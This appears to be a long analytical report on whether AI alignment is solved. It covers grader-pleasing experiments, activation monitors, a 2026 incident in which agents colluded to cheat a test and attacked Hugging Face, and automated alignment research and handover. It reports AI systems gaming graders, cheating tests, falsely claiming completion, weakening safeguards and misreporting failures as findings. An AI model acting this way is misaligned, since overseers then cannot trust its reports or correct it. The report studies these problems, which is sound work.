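Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do what it believes the grader will reward instead of what its developer wants. The grader, a program or another model, scores each attempt at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. While the grader rewards what the developer wants, both rules produce the same behaviour, so training can't penalise the model for learning the wrong one. The behaviour differs when the grader makes a mistake or when there is no grader.

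Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found a way to tell them apart. They changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed. Simply telling the model would not have worked well, because the claims were false and often implausible. They trained the beliefs in instead:

1. They invented two opposite worlds. In one, the grader rewards Python code that builds lists with "comprehensions" and users prefer "for-loops", two ways of doing the same job. In the other, the preferences are swapped.
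2. A language model wrote roughly 4,600 documents about each party's preference in each world, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the model had nothing to imitate.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each world's documents.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions.

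If R₁ is the rate of comprehensions in the world where the grader likes them and R₂ is the rate in the world where users do, the measure is:

gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful near 0% and 100%, where a rate can change only slightly. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%.

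Højmark and colleagues found that they had to set two parties against each other. In an early attempt with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leaders must want it too, and adopted it. The researchers also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time.

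They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. The run trained the model for capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while results changed little in comparisons that left the grader out.

In another test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and others said the reverse. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late snapshot broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively.

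The 9% should worry a developer as much as the 87%, because anyone who tested the late snapshot while it believed that honesty would be rewarded would have seen a fairly honest model and learned little about what it would do under a different belief. When a model learns the wrong rule, developers usually add training cases in which the right and wrong rules lead to different behaviour. That may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will pass the new cases too. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, and they offer a way to measure it but not a way to fix it.

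Their results cover coding environments, and these snapshots lacked the safety training that released models get. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret such behaviour. An essay on Redwood Research's blog, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes present models as pursuing apparent success at the task through a jumble of habits rewarded in training, rather than through a coherent plan or deliberate sabotage. The writer mainly blames poor reinforcement learning, which sounds fixable, but still expects catastrophe if nobody fixes the problem.

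### Reading a model's internals

A developer could avoid much of this guesswork by looking inside the model. A language model's internal state is long lists of numbers called activations. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break networks down into parts people could understand and to describe how those parts work together.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was putting more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach, and Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability now, to investigate misbehaviour and catch it as it happens. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, deciding to pick problems it could solve directly and measure progress by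 experiment (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Lindsey was also concerned that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that monitoring is incomplete and could get worse as AI develops.

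Researchers have had more success turning activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that leaves out something important should lower the reward.

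Anthropic used the method when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it turned up things that Claude seemed to believe but had not written down. In a separate test, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned did better with the tool than without it. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that works for them but misleads a human reader. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

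Such tools can help with the problem of models that please their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.8's activations during training. It found signs that the model was thinking about its grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading, so reading the text alone would not have revealed this. But the detection rate doesn't show how many cases the monitor missed. To establish from a superintelligence's internals that it is safe, a developer would have to show that it had no harmful aim. That seems to require something close to the complete account that both teams no longer prioritize.

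### What the Hugging Face incident shows

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest sign so far that these are practical problems. Greenblatt's group and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack.

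The agents' reasons closely match the findings on grader-pleasing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing. Greenblatt found that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. The difficulty of the tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible.

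The incident is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because these agents were not superintelligent and OpenAI believes that ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. When OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to break into infrastructure dropped more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. The outside investigators did not examine either claim, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded safeguards. But if OpenAI is right, the incident was largely a failure to use methods it already had. Some agents also refused to take part, and Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

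In fearing a similar but more capable swarm, Amodei assumes that misalignment will persist as capabilities grow. Leike's figures for 2025 suggest that it can fall. But the model mainly responsible for the attack was among OpenAI's newest, and OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to it. OpenAI had not meant to teach this cheating, and it took its leaders weeks to understand what was happening, although one of its teams had seen signs in late May. OpenAI has therefore not yet solved misalignment in its current models, let alone in far more capable ones.

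### What developers have admitted

When OpenAI admitted in July 2023 that it had no solution, it also gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to try to find one. Leike and Sutskever were to lead a new "Superalignment" team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems, mostly by building an AI system to do the research, as Leike explained on the podcast AXRP (2023).

Later statements have been consistent with the first. In recommendations published in November 2025, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and wrote that obviously no one should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on two OpenAI posts, one about how much research its agents were doing and the other an essay by Pachocki, "An Alien Mind", which amounted to another admission.

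| Date | Developer | What it acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | It has no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | The idea of using more capable models to align superintelligence is "not yet proven" |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | The field is far from being able to certify a model by understanding it |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Aligning and controlling superintelligence "requires more technical work" |
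| January 2026 | Anthropic (Leike) | The hard part of alignment is still "an unsolved problem" |
| September 2026 | OpenAI (Pachocki) | Alignment techniques are inadequate for what is coming, and monitoring is starting to fail |
| September 2026 | Anthropic (Amodei) | Unchecked self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control |

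Some of these statements are vague, and some supported a policy the company wanted, such as shared limits on training. Leike wrote on his personal blog, not for Anthropic. Still, the statements come from three competitors over more than three years, and any of the three would have a lot to gain from announcing a solution. They are hard to reconcile with the possibility that a developer secretly knows how to control a superintelligence. If Anthropic had such a method, the head of its Alignment Science team would have to be either unaware of it or lying. Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman wrote in November that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, which they would have little reason to say if they already had a method.

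Developers are more confident about their current models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had severe misalignment that was both widespread and unknown to the company, partly because of its experience with earlier models. But it acknowledged as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models would be least useful for a superintelligence unlike any of them.

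### How hard the problem is

Researchers who agree that the problem is unsolved still disagree widely about how hard it will be. Leike is more optimistic than he has ever been, and his post is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Early in 2025, models that cheated on tests and lied to users made him nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". He thinks simple fixes have worked surprisingly well, and that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build an AI researcher they trust to do it.

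Amodei believes AI can be built safely, but others are more confident. Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer reports that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

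Much of this optimism depends on being able to recover from mistakes. Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. That holds if progress is smooth and no new model gains a decisive advantage. He and Leike set out their views around the turn of the year. By September, Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer. Faster progress can still be smooth, but it leaves less time to learn from each failure before the next model arrives. Leike had raised this possibility himself. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post from March, gives a less hopeful reading of the same trends, in which more capable models are more aligned but the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

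Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues, he considers most current language models pretty well aligned. He thinks it would be a close choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want on careful reflection and what a median human would. His concern is with overseeing systems smarter than people, and today's models offer little evidence about that. He and Leike, who also works at Anthropic, mostly agree on what is known. They differ more in how they expect overseeing such systems to go, which nobody has been able to test.

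Christiano, who helped develop both training from human feedback and debate, is more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He is worried about the third open problem, which is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

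Even if a solution exists, developers may not find it or use it in time. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He estimates that they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and that it could fall to about 7% with international coordination and serious investment in safety.

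All these people are basing their forecasts on systems that humans can still check. Nobody has built a working method for controlling a superintelligence, or proved that such a method exists, so the problem is not known to be solvable.

The claim that control is impossible is much stronger, and there is little evidence for it. Anthropic's 2023 *Core Views* allowed for the possibility in its pessimistic scenario. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for it. Suppose a procedure could decide, for any program, whether running it would harm people. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if P eventually stops, so the procedure would also reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the harm-detecting procedure cannot exist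 either. But the proof rules out only a test that works on every possible program. A developer needs to check only the system it builds, and it can choose a design that is easier to check.

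## The hope that AI systems will solve alignment

OpenAI and Anthropic are counting on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work of figuring out how to control a superintelligence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason for trying this. AI labour could soon enormously speed up the development of more capable systems, and if it does, safety work that still depends on a limited number of slow human researchers will fall behind. Carlsmith sees many ways the approach could fail, but thinks people should try extremely hard to make it work.

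### How the loop works

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, set out a typical version of the plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*:

1. The developer builds a model that can do the work of a human researcher and confirms that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim.
2. Many copies of this model work with human researchers on how to align a slightly more capable successor.
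3. The developer combines the results into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the successor goes to work, and its jobs include research on aligning the model after it.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, and AI systems do a larger share of the research each time.

On this plan, people never have to align a superintelligence directly. They align the first model, and each generation then helps with the next.

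Everything later depends on the first model's research, so that model has to be trustworthy. If it is scheming, it can sabotage the work and help produce a successor that also schemes. Developers already give agents enough access to do such damage. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A scheming agent could do the same, though an agent could also weaken safeguards without scheming.

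The first model also has to be good enough at research. It and the human researchers might fail to find a way to align the successor. That would be the safest kind of failure, because the developer would know about it and could stop, although its competitors might carry on.

An error in the research that everybody missed would be much worse. The developer would then deploy a misaligned successor, believing it was aligned, and ask it to help align the next one. Bowkis and colleagues add that each assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the successor's own research. Even a well-behaved successor might produce work that nobody could check, and the developer would have to either stop or continue on trust.

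The risks also accumulate from one round to the next. Let q₁ be the probability that the first round goes right, and let each later q be the probability that its round goes right if all the earlier ones did. Then:

P(all n rounds go right) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If each of ten rounds has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. It falls to about 60% if each round has a 95% chance. Taking smaller steps should make each round safer, but the developer then needs more rounds. Nobody has measured these probabilities.

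### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

Automated alignment research was the last stage of OpenAI's 2022 approach, and a year later it became the main goal of the company's Superalignment team. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* quotes what OpenAI thought it needed: a training method that would scale, a way to validate the resulting model, and a stress test of the whole process. The writer reports little hope for the approach among people who thought alignment was hard, but admits that the sample was biased.

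The team later collapsed and Leike moved to Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that getting AI systems to solve alignment is now central to Anthropic's strategy too, as they write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

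The automated AI researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028 is a broader goal than the Superalignment team's, because it is supposed to advance deep learning as well as alignment. OpenAI reasons, correctly, that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher. But the same system can also build more capable models, which could leave the company less time to find a solution. OpenAI accepts that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace. It also wrote that it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI [recursive self-improvement]".

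### How much research AI systems can do now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied a lot with the kind of work. EconoTimes reported that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, so the rise does not measure capability alone.

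By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But people at OpenAI still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

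Contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracks. OpenAI attributed this partly to new staff and partly to the Hugging Face incident.

Outside the companies, the research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They warned that this did not mean the models were 65% of the way to automating the work, since the standards they met may have been the easier ones. Models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement.

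While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If an AI made the same mistake when testing whether a new model deceives its users, the runs that ended early would contain no deception, and the new model would look safer than it was.

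In November Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met its standard for employees. Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Still, models may soon meet the standard. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually managed it on the first try.

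### Research that is hard to check

The success rates OpenAI published in September cover only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which excludes a lot of alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's distinction between "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and "fuzzy" tasks, where they don't. Capabilities research is mostly crisp, because researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. An AI system can run the tests, but somebody still has to make the fuzzy judgement of what the results imply about how the model will behave when it has real power.

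A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* concluded that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can ultimately judge it by objective measures such as revenue and can recover from a failure and try again. If the commenter is right, automated research would produce more capable models faster than it produced ways to align them.

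Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful, because other sciences and capabilities research also involve work that is hard to evaluate. This difficulty should slow them down too, and companies have strong commercial reasons to overcome it. But he cautions that mistakes in those fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment, and that a general solution may arrive only after AI systems have begun improving themselves so fast that little time remains for alignment.

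So far, the evidence that AI systems can do alignment research comes mostly from tasks that can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The study compared them with 28 people who each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on the failure in question. The paper lists as a limitation that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made OpenAI's o3 side with its grader.

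*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes an experiment on a fuzzier task, writing plans for alignment experiments. Researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, using about 300 proposals from training programmes for safety researchers. Training against a weak grader produced 39% of the improvement that training on expert grades did. People grading a superhuman alignment researcher would be in the weak grader's position, with no expert to tell them how much they were missing.

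### Whether people could recognise a solution

Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan fails even if the AI systems are brilliant. In their view, solving alignment takes so much skill that any AI able to do it would also be smart enough to be dangerous and deceptive. People who could not solve the problem themselves would then have to judge whether a proposed solution was correct and whether it was a trap. A developer could reject every plan in which it found a flaw and ask for another, but this would not help much, because it might end up with a plan too complicated for its staff to find the flaws.

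They add that the field can't tell good plans from bad ones even now, when humans write all the plans, nobody is trying to fool anyone and there are years to think. This part of the argument depends on their judgement of which plans are bad, which people at the companies would dispute. Other critics object that a developer relying on the loop doesn't know what it is taking on, because it considers the problem too hard for its own staff, can't say how much too hard, and is counting on a method that nobody has used on such a problem.

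Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar worry without assuming that any AI is deceptive. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the ones that remain tend to be those people miss. AI systems may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as saving a test for sceming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model. Models from spring 2026 already show signs of trouble on difficult work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

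A developer could also go wrong by combining sound papers badly. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models work, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is false in a way that makes every conclusion wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Copies of one model share training data and ways of reasoning, so their papers are likely to share errors in this way. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing scalable oversight methods have no good way to combine evidence with shared errors.

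Defenders of the loop can reply that checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, as OpenAI assumed in 2022. An agent that claims to have found a hole in a monitoring system can demonstrate it to a reviewer who would never have found it. Researchers can confirm that an input makes a model misbehave by running the model on it. They can test a tool for detecting hidden aims on models in which they have planted such aims. These are valuable parts of alignment research, and AI systems could do much of this work.

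However, this works much better for showing that a model is unsafe than for showing that it is safe. One example proves that a model can misbehave, but a safety assessment needs to conclude that it never will, which no number of clean tests can prove. A mathematical proof of safety would be easy to check, but somebody would first have to define "safe" precisely and judge whether the definition captured what people meant.

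The other half of the reply is that people don't have to reach superintelligence in one step. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, people working with the previous model may be able to follow most of what the new one does and correct small mistakes before they grow. Leike is optimistic for a similar reason, since he thinks people only need to build one AI researcher they can trust.

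Science has often corrected its own mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Their error did little harm in the decades it lasted, but developers may discover a mistake in alignment only after deploying a model that can do serious harm. Today's models have misbehaved in public without causing a catastrophe, and developers have learned from it. So the reply is fairly strong for the first few rounds of the loop, while a misaligned model can do only limited damage, but much weaker for the last rounds, when the models are most capable and a single mistake might be permanent.

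Researchers could test how well people check such work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI assistance helps non-experts judge problems that normally only experts can judge. They also suggest having one group of agents hide errors in a collection of papers while another group helps people find them. The results would give developers some evidence for the probabilities that are multiplied together in the loop, at least for its early rounds.

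### The dispute over handover

Bowkis and colleagues compare human researchers in the late stages of the loop to a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Once AI systems outperform people at every relevant alignment task, the developer gives the systems the main responsibility for the research. People could still refuse to continue, but they would have to base that decision almost entirely on what the AI systems told them.

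Some people in the industry expect that giving up control of research will lead to giving up control of society. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described a conversation from her first three weeks in San Francisco. An employee of a big AI company told her that after superintelligence he could "not see any other option" than permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it was much better than everyone dying.

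Teslo found that many people saw such a handover as one of the better outcomes, but few could describe it concretely. She considered *AI 2040* the most concrete account. She quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubted that anyone could ever establish this, and asked what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

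Two weeks later the dispute reached Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), citing people familiar with internal discussions, reported that some of the company's employees agreed that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. A slide disclosed in litigation had described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also cited Amodei, who said in 2024 that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give people orders, and in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

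Amodei responded the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" and wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks, though, describe delegation, and people can take back a delegated decision. A city that lets AI run its ambulances can return to human dispatchers, at least while it still employs some. Handover, in the sense used here, begins when people can no longer take the decision back.

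In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and considers other Anthropic leaders much more explicit. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects to the whole enterprise, arguing that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would.

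Leike has also denied that he supports handover. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by monitoring AI systems closely and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. He thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path. His approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, relays both men's positions. He thinks Barak's post is excellent for its type, but finds no plan in it beyond improving current methods step by step and hoping for the best. He believes that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted and have nothing better to offer. He concludes that "The Plan is No Plan". He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

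### A destination the public would reject

This dispute suggests another reason published plans are vague. Some developers may have a destination in mind but leave it out because the public would not accept it.

There is some evidence for this. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handover, and reports that the view is even more common inside the companies, while the general public dislikes it intensely. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called the expectation of handover a "silent consensus". Mills found that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it was feeding a public and political backlash. People who fear that backlash have a reason to leave handover out of a published plan.

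The evidence that any company has settled on handover is much weaker. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and Mowshowitz suspects that the executives criticising Anthropic were largely repeating a line from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. He also found Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. Employees who expect handover may also be predicting it rather than planning it, since a company could reach that point without choosing to. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal.

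An unpopular goal would also explain only part of what developers' plans leave out. If developers knew how to control a superintelligence and were hiding only what they meant to do with it, we would expect their documents to be detailed about methods and vague about the world that follows. But the documents become vague about methods too. Developers who planned to hand power to an AI would still need methods for aligning it, because even Alexander would hand over power only to an AI that people had established was fully aligned.

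## What a candid plan would contain, step by step

The second premise is that a candid end-to-end plan has to include what each step relies on and how good the evidence is. One way to test this is to draft such a plan and see what it contains.

The plan below follows the route that OpenAI and Anthropic favour, in which a trustworthy model helps people align a stronger one. It is an illustration written for this report, and no developer has adopted it. A step counts as demonstrated if somebody has made it work on the kind of task the plan needs, as partly supported if it has worked only in easier conditions, and as untested if nobody has direct evidence.

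| Step | What it relies on | Evidence today | What would show failure | Fallback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a model with no hidden aims | Training teaches the model what its developer wants, and not just what its grader rewards | Newer models do better in audits, but reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o3 side with its grader | Behaviour changes with what the model believes about its grader | Retrain, and restrict the model in the meantime | Partly supported |
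| 2. Detect hidden aims if it has them | Tests the model can't recognise, or tools that read its internals | Tools help find aims that researchers planted, but nobody knows how many real ones they miss | Auditors miss planted aims | Treat the model as untrusted | Partly supported |
| 3. Use it for alignment research | The model is good enough at research, and does not sabotage it | AI systems complete many short tasks and reduce some well-measured alignment failures | Results don't replicate, or agents weaken safeguards | Give the model only narrow tasks | Demonstrated for tasks people can score |
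| 4. Check that research | People, with AI help, can judge work they could not have done | Debate helps judges who lack information, but there is little progress on fuzzy tasks | Reviewers pass errors that someone planted | Use only results that an experiment or proof can confirm | Partly supported |
| 5. Carry the assurance over to a stronger model | Methods that worked on models people could check still work on one they can't | None that is direct | Possibly nothing, until the model does harm | Take a smaller step, or go back to the older model | Untested |
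| 6. Stop if a check fails | A threshold set in advance, and leaders willing to bear the cost | OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused or delayed training for a matter of weeks | Leaders reinterpret the threshold after a failed check | A regulator orders the stop | Partly supported |
| 7. Keep rivals from going ahead regardless | An agreement that governments can verify and enforce | Proposals only | A rival passes the limit, or inspectors can't account for its chips | Sanctions, or a race with whatever safeguards exist | Untested |

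This plan does expose unsolved alignment problems. Steps 5 and 7 rest on untested assumptions, and step 4 requires judging research that people can't follow, which is still an open problem. The one step marked as demonstrated has been demonstrated only for the easier part of the work.

In most rows, a failure would leave a trace to look for. Step 5 is different because a model with a hidden aim has a reason to behave well while it is too weak to succeed. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, discussed this in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. He said that AI systems at some point go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and that a developer's methods have to keep working across that change. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is unlikely, but he does not base this on how well current models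 behave, since he thinks they haven't yet posed the problems that originally worried him.

Nobody seems to have a strong argument that step 5 will work. Reed (2026) interviewed a researcher whose new non-profit, Resolution, is pursuing neglected approaches to alignment. The researcher thought the leading companies had broadly similar plans that might succeed, but he knew of no strong argument that they would. He expected a crucial "phase shift" as models moved beyond human intelligence.

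Step 6 also needs step 7, because a developer that stops while its rivals continue may only give them the lead. The other steps need time too. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thinks people could probably solve alignment with enough time but won't have enough on the current course. If he is right, step 7 may do the most to help alignment research succeed, even though it depends on that research the least.

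### What the steps add up to

The chances of necessary steps multiply, like those of the rounds in automated alignment research. Suppose there are five necessary steps, each independent of the others and each with an 80% chance of working. The chance that they all work is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If a plan has five steps and each works 80% of the time, the plan succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each step also has a fallback that rescues half of its failures, the plan gets past each step 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9) and succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

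These percentages are only examples, and the method has a well-known flaw, which is that a sceptic can make almost any project look hopeless by cutting it into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities. The result is fair only if every step is necessary, but step 2 of the plan above has nothing to find if the model from step 1 has no hidden aims. Suppose training works 80% of the time, and the developer catches and corrects 80% of the failures. Then the first two steps together succeed 96% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), and with three more steps at 80% the plan succeeds about 49% of the time.

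A developer that had completed the first four steps would also know far more about its models than anyone does now, so it would probably have a better chance of succeeding at step 5 than an outsider would estimate today.

Developers often rely on several safeguards at once, so that only one of them has to work. This reverses the arithmetic. If three independent safeguards each fail 20% of the time, they all fail together only 0.8% of the time:

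0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

However, if whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the other two, they all fail together up to 20% of the time, and the developer might as well have had one. Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can tell when people are testing it, and that this ability defeats all three safeguards. For each safeguard still to fail 20% of the time overall, it has to fail about 11% of the time when the model can't tell. The chance that all three fail is then:

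0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

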